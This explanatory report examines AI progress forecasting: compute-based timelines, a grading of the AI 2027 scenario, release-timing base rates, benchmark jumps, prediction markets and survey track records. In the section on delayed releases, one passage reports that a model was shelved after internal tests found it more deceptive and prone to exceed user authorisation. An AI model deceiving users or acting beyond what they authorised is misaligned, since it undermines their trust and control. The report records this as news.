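All three methods give similar dates, which Eli Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because they all use the same model of how effective compute grows, and the same people chose the uncertain inputs with the other results in view. Each author then weighted the three methods separately, and the resulting final forecasts agree less. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is November 2027, Brendan Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. Lifland gives a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070. The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically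 possible, so a deliberate slowdown could delay the automated coder without proving any of them wrong.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario included many figures for 2025 that could be checked by early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expressed the results as a pace multiplier, where 1 means the world is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

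OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months, until October. Dividing two months by six gives a pace of about 0.33 relative to the scenario. For a benchmark score, one can divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. AI 2027 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, for a pace of about 0.2.

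Some other measures were on pace or ahead. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. Computing power grew roughly as expected, except perhaps for the largest single training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo guess that no company had done a substantially larger one since GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but they are very unsure. Most of the qualitative predictions were also accurate. For instance, AI assistants that operate a computer appeared but struggled to attract many users.

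The result for task horizons depends on which curve counts as the forecast. METR's horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's originally published chart, which contained an error. Coding uplift was behind the forecast, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. For coding uplift, the group itself had supplied the prediction, the starting point and the outcome.

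Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse indicator. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

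The scenario's transition from coding automation to superintelligence lasts from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods become 32 and 49 months, so the transition runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70% it runs from October 2027 to January 2029, and at 90% from March 2027 to March 2028. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the pace to slow because they think training compute and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly. With that adjustment to the 65% case, their model gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

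### Testing a model before its date arrives

Alexander says the median from biological anchors is twenty years too late. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so he must be comparing that median with newer forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Crox's report card could check how fast the supply of effective compute was growing, but not *R*.

The passage of time without transformative AI can rule out only low values of *R*. By Epoch's figures, effective compute grew about a million-fold between 2020 and 2026, to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. If that were enough, someone should have trained transformative AI by now, or be about to. This counts against some of the smallest requirements, but effective compute has not yet reached Cotra's medians of 10³¹ to 10³⁸. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 10³¹ in late 2027 and 10³⁸ around 2034, so the biological anchors will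 be tested much sooner than Cotra's own dates suggested. A failure to produce transformative AI by the late 2030s would mean that *R* was higher than her main hypotheses implied, or that effective compute was the wrong measure.

The grading of AI 2027 has a related limit. The scenario's most important claim is that AI will greatly speed up AI research once it can do most of the coding, but the 2025 predictions cover a period before that was supposed to happen. Two models can agree closely over such a period and still give very different dates. In the task-horizon example, the curve with *r* = 1 rises 8-fold in the first year and the curve with *r* = 0.9 rises 10.4-fold. They differ by a factor of 1.3, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, yet they reach their twentieth doubling almost four years apart.

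The check still helps test models that predicted something quite different for 2025. A pace of 65% to 90% is hard to reconcile with a forecast that progress would nearly stop, and it also makes a literal version of AI 2027 less likely. It is much less useful for distinguishing between forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and in 2032.

It also matters who grades the forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, though they published all their quantitative predictions and results in a spreadsheet so others can check them. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent tests of influential compute-based models, like those that climate and economic models receive. Testers would vary the main assumptions to see how far the predicted dates move, and would keep comparing the predictions with outcomes.

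The speed-up of AI research is the most useful part of these models to watch, because the dates depend heavily on it and companies can already measure it. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, includes all of Davidson's guess of 1.3 to 1.8, so it doesn't yet show which end of that guess is closer to the truth. Some of the speed-up may also come from more staff and chips.

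## Signals of model releases and capability jumps over weeks

Trends help little in forecasting the next few weeks, because the public frontier rises in jumps. Between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 11.3 points, an average of 1.2 points every four weeks. In Epoch AI's table, though, the top score stayed at 157.9 for the 49 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, then rose by 3.4 points on the day GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Forecasting that score four weeks ahead therefore mostly means forecasting whether a company will release a better model in that time.

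### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve every game, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, was surprised that the next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. szatkus1 (2026), in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, reposted the foundation's announcement of a small advance on 1 June. Two large jumps followed, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

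| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.5 |

The last column uses the logit scale, on which steady progress is a straight line. Extending the line from March to June would have predicted a score of 3% or 4% on 24 July, when the best score was 30%. Extending the much steeper line from June to July would have predicted 85% on 3 September, when the best score was 63%. The first forecast was too low and the second too high, although both were for only six to eight weeks ahead.

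A score can also jump without a new model. The harness, the software that connects a model to a benchmark, determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) describes the effect of letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material instead of losing it.

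Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness with those two features. OpenAI's July post was therefore an early sign that whether a forecast of September's best score was right could depend on the harness. Many readers still missed the difference after the scores came out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol mixes two harnesses, and admits that TNW's launch coverage did the same.

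### Waiting for a new leader

Past releases give a base rate for how soon the next jump will come. Epoch counts 17 changes of leader on its index from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The simplest model assumes that the chance of a change is the same every day, however long the current leader has been on top. If the median lead is *m* weeks, the chance of a change within *t* weeks is

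*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

With *m* = 7, that gives 33% within four weeks and 70% within twelve.

A constant rate doesn't fit the record very well. It would produce a few long leads that pull the average well above the median, so an average of 49 days would go with a median of 34. Claude 3 Opus took the lead on 29 February 2024, and GPT-5.5 Pro took it 784 days later, on 23 April 2026. The 16 completed leads between those dates average 49 days, about the same as their median. Setting the rate from the average instead of the median raises the two probabilities to 44% and 82%, but 14 of the 16 leads (88%) ended within twelve weeks.

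The leads are probably this regular because companies need time to train and test each new model. A slightly more realistic model has two stages, such as finishing the next model and preparing its release. If each stage has a constant rate and takes 3.5 weeks on average, then

*P*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + 2*t*/7) × e^(−2*t*/7),

which gives 32% within four weeks and 86% within twelve. The chance now also depends on how long the current leader has led. When a lead has already lasted eight weeks, the chance that it ends in the next four is 57%, while under a constant rate it would still be 33% (or 44%, using the average). Epoch lists five leads since GPT-4's that lasted more than eight weeks, and three of them were over by the end of the twelfth. Five cases can't settle the matter, but they fit the two-stage model better.

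The rate at which new models take the lead has changed over time. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. If the rate were constant and leads averaged 49 days, the probability of a lead lasting that long would be less than 1 in 1,000. Rival companies also sometimes release models on the same day, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 5 February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. A pause in training could delay the next change in the lead.

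A new model often takes the lead by too small a margin to count as a capability shock. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, while Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5 is nine points wide. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. A forecaster interested in shocks would need to set a minimum gain and estimate a separate, lower rate for gains at least that large.

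### Release dates that slipped

A company's own announcement is the most direct public signal a forecaster can use to adjust the base rate, but announced dates are unreliable. Google previewed Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and said it would launch in June, but it didn't. In July the model appeared for about 30 minutes on Arena, a site where users compare models, and one user ran a single drawing test. Leaks then pointed to a launch within 48 hours, according to 新智元's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, a Chinese report on the episode. The next day, Bloomberg reported that development was months behind.

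Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro's coding ability was below Google's standard and that new training data added in late June hadn't helped enough. By 11 August, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved the model and would promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). The most specific signal had been wrong, although the signals had become more specific as the supposed launch approached.

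OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. People outside the company could hardly have predicted this from benchmark scores or computing power. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A forecast of a new Astra model by the end of the year would therefore have been correct, even though none came out in October.

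If GPT-6.2 is about as capable as GPT-6.1 would have been, OpenAI reached that capability between two and a half and seven weeks late, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 was due. If the task horizon doubles every four months, a delay of that length makes a forecast of the horizon too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, which is well within METR's measurement error. A delay like this can therefore make a forecast for next month badly wrong but has little effect on one for next year.

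A forecaster also needs to allow for the chance that an announced model never comes out. Suppose she puts that chance at 10%, and thinks that otherwise the model has a 70% chance of appearing in any given month. After one month without a release, the chance that the company has dropped it is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27%,

and after two months it is 55%. A missed deadline should therefore do more than move the expected date back by a month. For Gemini 3.5 Pro, this reasoning would have made cancellation a serious possibility by August, even without the SemiAnalysis report.

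### Previews and data centres

A limited preview is stronger evidence of a coming release than a promise is, because the model exists and outsiders can test it. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations and said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". A preview like this also reveals capability, and here ARC Prize published the model's scores the same day. Google was also testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners in July, but that didn't lead to a release. Google was still trying to fix the model, whereas OpenAI had published results and committed to a wider release within days.

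Previews also make it unclear what counts as a release. A forecast that Astra would come out by 3 September was right if access for a few organisations is enough, but possibly wrong if every subscriber must have access.

Data-centre construction is useful for forecasting over longer periods. Satellite images and power connections can show roughly how much computing power a company will have next year, and so how large a model it could train. They can't show whether a training run has finished or whether the model has passed its safety tests. Someone tracking construction would not have seen OpenAI's pause this autumn in training its most capable systems. Knowing about the pause would not have helped much to predict the release date either, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon after training resumed.

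### Prediction markets

Prediction markets combine these signals into a price. If a contract that pays $1 if a company releases a model by the end of the month trades at 40 cents, traders think the chance of release is roughly 40%, ignoring fees and the cost of tying up money. Other contracts pay based on which company leads a benchmark on a given date.

No published study seems to have scored markets on AI releases and leaderboards separately by forecast horizon, so there is no good evidence on whether their prices are more accurate one week ahead than twelve, or whether they beat a simple waiting-time model. A fair test would score the markets and the model on the same questions. If the true chance of a new leader within four weeks is 33%, a forecaster who always says 33% can expect a Brier score of 0.22, so a market needs to score below that to show skill.

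It could take years to establish whether a prediction market on leaderboard changes is more accurate than a constant forecast at the base rate. Suppose a well-calibrated market sometimes gives a probability of 60% and otherwise 20%, averaging 33%. Its expected Brier score is about 0.19, compared with 0.22 for always forecasting 33%. Luck affects the score on any one question much more than this small advantage does, so it would take about 100 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. A single leaderboard supplies only 13 non-overlapping four-week periods a year, so the test would last nearly eight years. Using several leaderboards would shorten it only somewhat, because one strong model can take the lead on all of them.

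Leaderboard markets also depend on how the leaderboard's owner calculates the scores. In June 2026 Epoch announced that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 to 160, as ProPakistani reported. In a later Epoch table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again, by 161.29 to 161.00, because Epoch refits the index. A trader who picked the better model could have lost money depending on when the contract settled.

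### A test of extra indicators

There have been too few AI releases to properly test a statistical model that combines the many available signals, but there is a large study of electronic components. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they took the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the best such level so far. They counted an improvement of more than about 26% since the last usable year as an advance.

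Across 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes of advance (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total logarithmic gain. The definitions used explain some of this pattern, because the frontier can't fall and small gains don't count as advances. Years with too few products also leave gaps, so an improvement spread over several years can look like a single jump.

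M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast advances a year ahead in 204 capabilities. One model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as its recent growth and the time since the last advance. A second model added twenty indicators of conditions such as the range of products on sale and competition between manufacturers. They tested both models on each year from 2005 to 2023, fitting them only to data from earlier years.

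The twenty extra indicators made the forecasts worse. They lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average, and lowered it in 15 of the 19 years. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen advance above a randomly chosen non-advance, so guessing scores 0.5. The larger model was also overconfident. When it forecast a 20% to 30% chance of an advance, one followed only 10.7% of the time.

Even the smaller model's probability forecasts showed little skill. Their Brier score was 0.0980, slightly worse than the 0.0975 that a constant forecast of 10.9% would have scored. That was the frequency of advances in the test set (262 of 2,393 cases), which nobody could have known exactly beforehand.

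The result applies only partly to AI because it concerns yearly changes in commercial components, and a product catalogue contains nothing like a chief executive's promise to launch in June. M'Hamdi and Jeong also lacked data on prices and sales, which might have been more useful, and they warn that sparse early data may have hurt the larger model. The statistical lesson should still apply, because a forecaster with 17 changes of leader has far less data than they did. With so few cases, adjusting a base rate for one or two strong signals is safer than estimating separate weights for twenty signals.

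### Share prices as a measure of surprise

Share prices can show afterwards how surprising a release or a delay was. In an event study, an analyst first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, then calculates the abnormal return on the day of the news,

*AR* = *R* − (*a* + *bR*ₘ),

where *R* is the share's return that day, *R*ₘ is the market's, and *a* and *b* come from ordinary days beforehand. Investors had already priced in whatever they expected, so the abnormal return reflects only the news that differed from expectations.

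Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 4% on 16 July 2026 after the report that Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed. An event study would subtract the effect of the market, but this example assumes for simplicity that the delay caused the whole fall. If a timely launch was worth a fraction *L* of the company's value compared with a delay, and investors gave it a probability *p*, the shares should fall by *pL* when investors learn of a delay and rise by (1 − *p*)*L* when a launch goes ahead. A 4% fall therefore implies that a timely launch was worth 5% of the company if investors had thought it 80% likely, or 8% if they had thought it 50% likely.

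The price reaction alone therefore can't separate how surprised investors were from how much the launch mattered to them. A prediction-market price from the day before could be used as an estimate of *p*. But investors may also have taken the delay as bad news about Google's later models, in which case the fall overstates the value of this launch.

Averaging over many releases reduces the noise from unrelated news, but in a simple average good and bad surprises cancel out. The average size of the reactions, ignoring their sign, is a better measure of surprise, provided the analyst compares it with the usual size of daily movements. Leaks also complicate the measurement by spreading the reaction over the days before a launch.

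Many of the most important models also came from companies without public shares. Bloomberg reported that when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut and OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027. Until those companies are listed, event studies of their releases have to use the shares of competitors, suppliers and investors, whose reactions are harder to interpret. For example, a strong new OpenAI model might hurt Alphabet as a competitor but help it by raising expectations for AI as a whole. Alphabet's shares might then hardly move, even if the model surprised investors.

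## The record of surveys, panels and tournaments

People can weigh trends, rumours and technical arguments that are hard to put into a formula, though this doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Five surveys, panels and tournaments have produced enough forecasts to check. Most of the questions that have come due had horizons of three years or less.

### A tournament on AI progress

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament from Metaculus, a public platform that combines its users' forecasts into one. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions about benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in parts of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions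 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, using the combined forecast at the moment each question closed.

Higher is better on his log score, unlike the one described earlier. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over a question's range scores zero. The combined forecast averaged 0.701 and scored above zero on about 70% of the questions. The average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17.

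AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, but the difference in scores could also come from the ranges that the question writers chose. A forecaster who knows only which outcomes are plausible scores ln 10, or 2.3, if the range is ten times as wide as the span of those outcomes, but only 0.7 if it is twice as wide.

Prieto tested for bias by finding the percentile of its forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. He found no overall bias across the 69 questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. When a forecast was too high, it was often much too high. Outcomes fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, whereas if the forecasts were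 calibrated, four times as many would fall between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

The errors on computing power and papers may have little to do with AI. Prieto notes that some computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a half-year depends on conference deadlines. Metaculus users also don't consistently show the bias found on benchmarks. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak and inconclusive signs that they expected faster progress than occurred.

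Prieto also looked for an effect of forecast horizon, measured from when a question closed to when it resolved. He found none, but his test was too imprecise to detect an effect of the expected size. The 95% interval for the change in log score ran from −0.002 to 0.002, presumably per day, which would be about ±0.7 per year.

Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests how large a change to expect. With data on five past yearly changes, the normalised squared error is 0.55 at half a year and 2.8 at two years, so the typical error is 2.3 times as large at the longer horizon. A calibrated forecaster has to spread her probability 2.3 times as widely, which lowers her log score by ln 2.3, or 0.8. The two horizons are a year and a half apart, so her score falls by about 0.5 per year of added horizon, which is well within the interval. Prieto's test would have detected a decline of that size only about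 30% of the time. The decline would need to be about twice as steep for an 80% chance of detection.

The choice of ranges could also have hidden an effect. If the question writers made ranges 2.3 times as wide for questions about more distant dates, the log score wouldn't fall at all, even though the errors grew. The test compared horizons of under a year with those of around two years, so it provides little evidence about longer ones.

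### Experts and superforecasters, 2022 to 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters (people selected for a strong record in past forecasting tournaments), and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to give arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

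By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
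| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' joint probability for them would be 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four depend on the general pace of progress in language models, so the evidence in the experts' favor is much weaker than a factor of 65.

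Experts may also have done better on AI because they expect more from technology in general. On climate technology, both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate and AI experts were largely different people, but experts who tend to expect fast progress in their own field would produce both results.

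Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did worse than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change forecast would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where even the forecasters who expected improvement expected too little.

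The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on these questions to judge whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. But participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so it favoured neither the optimists nor the pessimists. A more direct test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

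### AI Digest's survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on what they expected the state of AI to be a year later. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three quarters of the respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than most AI researchers do.

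| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |

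Where the table gives two starting scores, the second was the record after OpenAI announced o3. o3 set the record on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held it on RE-Bench. The organisers didn't update the reference scores until several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents reasoned from the old ones. RE-Bench uses a scale on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, rather than a percentage. The RE-Bench outcome comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

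The medians were much closer to the actual results than those of the 2022 tournament, with some too high and others too low. But the respondents weren't good at predicting which benchmarks would improve fastest. The median forecast implied a gain of about 1.1 logits on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified (counting from o3's score on the latter). The actual gains were 2.1 logits on Cybench and 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they would draw attention to their models' ability to hack.

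These forecasters followed AI closely, had seen two more years of rapid progress than the 2022 participants, and were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three. The results don't show how much each advantage mattered, but expecting human-level AI by 2030 doesn't seem to have helped. Respondents who expected this made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and were no more accurate.

Half of the survey covered consequences. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its models under its 2023 safety framework.

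| Risk | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The Brier score over the three questions that resolved is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Three questions are far too few to measure skill, but the 30% forecast stands out. Many respondents correctly doubted that a model would help experts invent a new kind of biological threat, but they missed the other way to reach the high level, which was to give people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known threat.

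The respondents expected the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only 0.625%. They underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which ended the year at almost twice the median forecast.

### A monthly panel of experts

All these exercises collected only one set of forecasts. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month, and it plans to continue for three years. Repeating the survey lets researchers measure both how accurate people are and how quickly they change their minds. The second wave, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, 2025). The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people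 from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

The panel's medians don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in forecasts to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and roughly half to disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, a range that reflects the whole panel should be about 40% wider (a factor of √2) than a typical expert's own range.

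In the panel's first waves, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public thought that AI systems would saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of the panel. He forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A straight line on the logit scale between his two forecasts reaches 94% around April 2030, so the best score reached that level about three and a half years earlier than his forecasts implied.

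The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the survey's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. Respondents forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030.

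Todd gives a much higher figure for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025, but the difference may be only three problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post noted that the set contained 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving eight would give 53%, so Todd may have used a later result or another model on a set of the same size. With so few problems, the 95% interval around five out of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%, which includes Todd's figure.

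Both figures support Todd's conclusion that the panel's forecast of 14% was too low, but the error is 1.1 logits if the score was 33% and nearly 2 if it was 53%. The same reader also thought that GPT-5.2's score exaggerated the advance. Before GPT-5.2 came out, the four best models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them. Some forecasters did well despite the panel's low median, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

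**The task horizon at 80% success.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% task horizon METR had reported was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast how long this horizon would be by the end of 2026 and what year it would reach eight hours. The doubling times below are calculated from those forecasts, counting from the day the survey opened and allowing for the horizon to reach eight hours at any point in the forecast year.

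| Group | End of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85 to 93 months |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 were close to METR's trend since 2019, in which the time horizon doubles about every seven months, even though horizons had grown faster than that since 2024. The experts' forecast for 2026 was also hard to reconcile with their median date for an eight-hour horizon. At the pace they expected for 2026, the horizon would grow from 3.4 to eight hours by about September 2027, two years or more before that date. Medians of different questions don't have to be consistent, but nothing in METR's data suggests the sudden slowdown that would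 reconcile these two. The experts seem to have been more cautious when asked for a date than when asked for the length of the horizon.

On 8 May, near the end of the survey, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart. Todd writes that AI had already reached three hours in April, presumably dating this by the model's release. If so, many panellists were forecasting for December a level that an existing model had reached before METR published the result, and part of their error came from out-of-date information about what AI could already do. Todd's forecast of six hours implies a doubling time of about four months from the same starting point. The eight-hour mark may also be close, since the working-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra implies 7 to 10 hours at 80% success.

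### How far Todd's scorecard holds

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months. He writes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off and AI experts somewhat less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel's own reports show errors in the same general direction. The outcome fell outside Todd's interval on two of his five panel forecasts, and both times he had predicted much slower progress than occurred.

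His ranking of superforecasters below experts has less support. It matches the results of the 2022 tournament, but that took place before the period he scores. In the panel's surveys the two groups usually gave similar answers, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. But on the task horizon, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2026 was slightly higher than the experts', and their date for reaching an eight-hour horizon was two years earlier.

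Todd is also generous to company leaders. He suggests that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But an event that takes 18 months instead of six takes three times as long as predicted, a proportionally larger error than some he criticises in other groups.

Like Cotra's August review, the scorecard counts questions before their deadlines, which biases it towards finding that forecasts were too low. Scoring all the questions for 2026 would be fairer, because it would include those on which little has happened. Todd mentions some of these. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

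### AI researchers on mathematics

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers about much longer horizons. For its latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 2,052 people answered and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, when the forecasts were 21 months old.

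The low response rate makes it hard to know whom the answers represent. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. If employees of these companies expect faster progress than academics do, the two biases work in opposite directions.

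*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. The analyst then fits a continuous probability curve to each person's three points and combines the curves. Both steps require choices that can change the published date. For example, if three researchers give probabilities of 90%, 20% and 10% that a milestone will happen by 2040, their mean is 40% and their median is 20%, so a combined curve based on means would reach 50% sooner than one based on medians.

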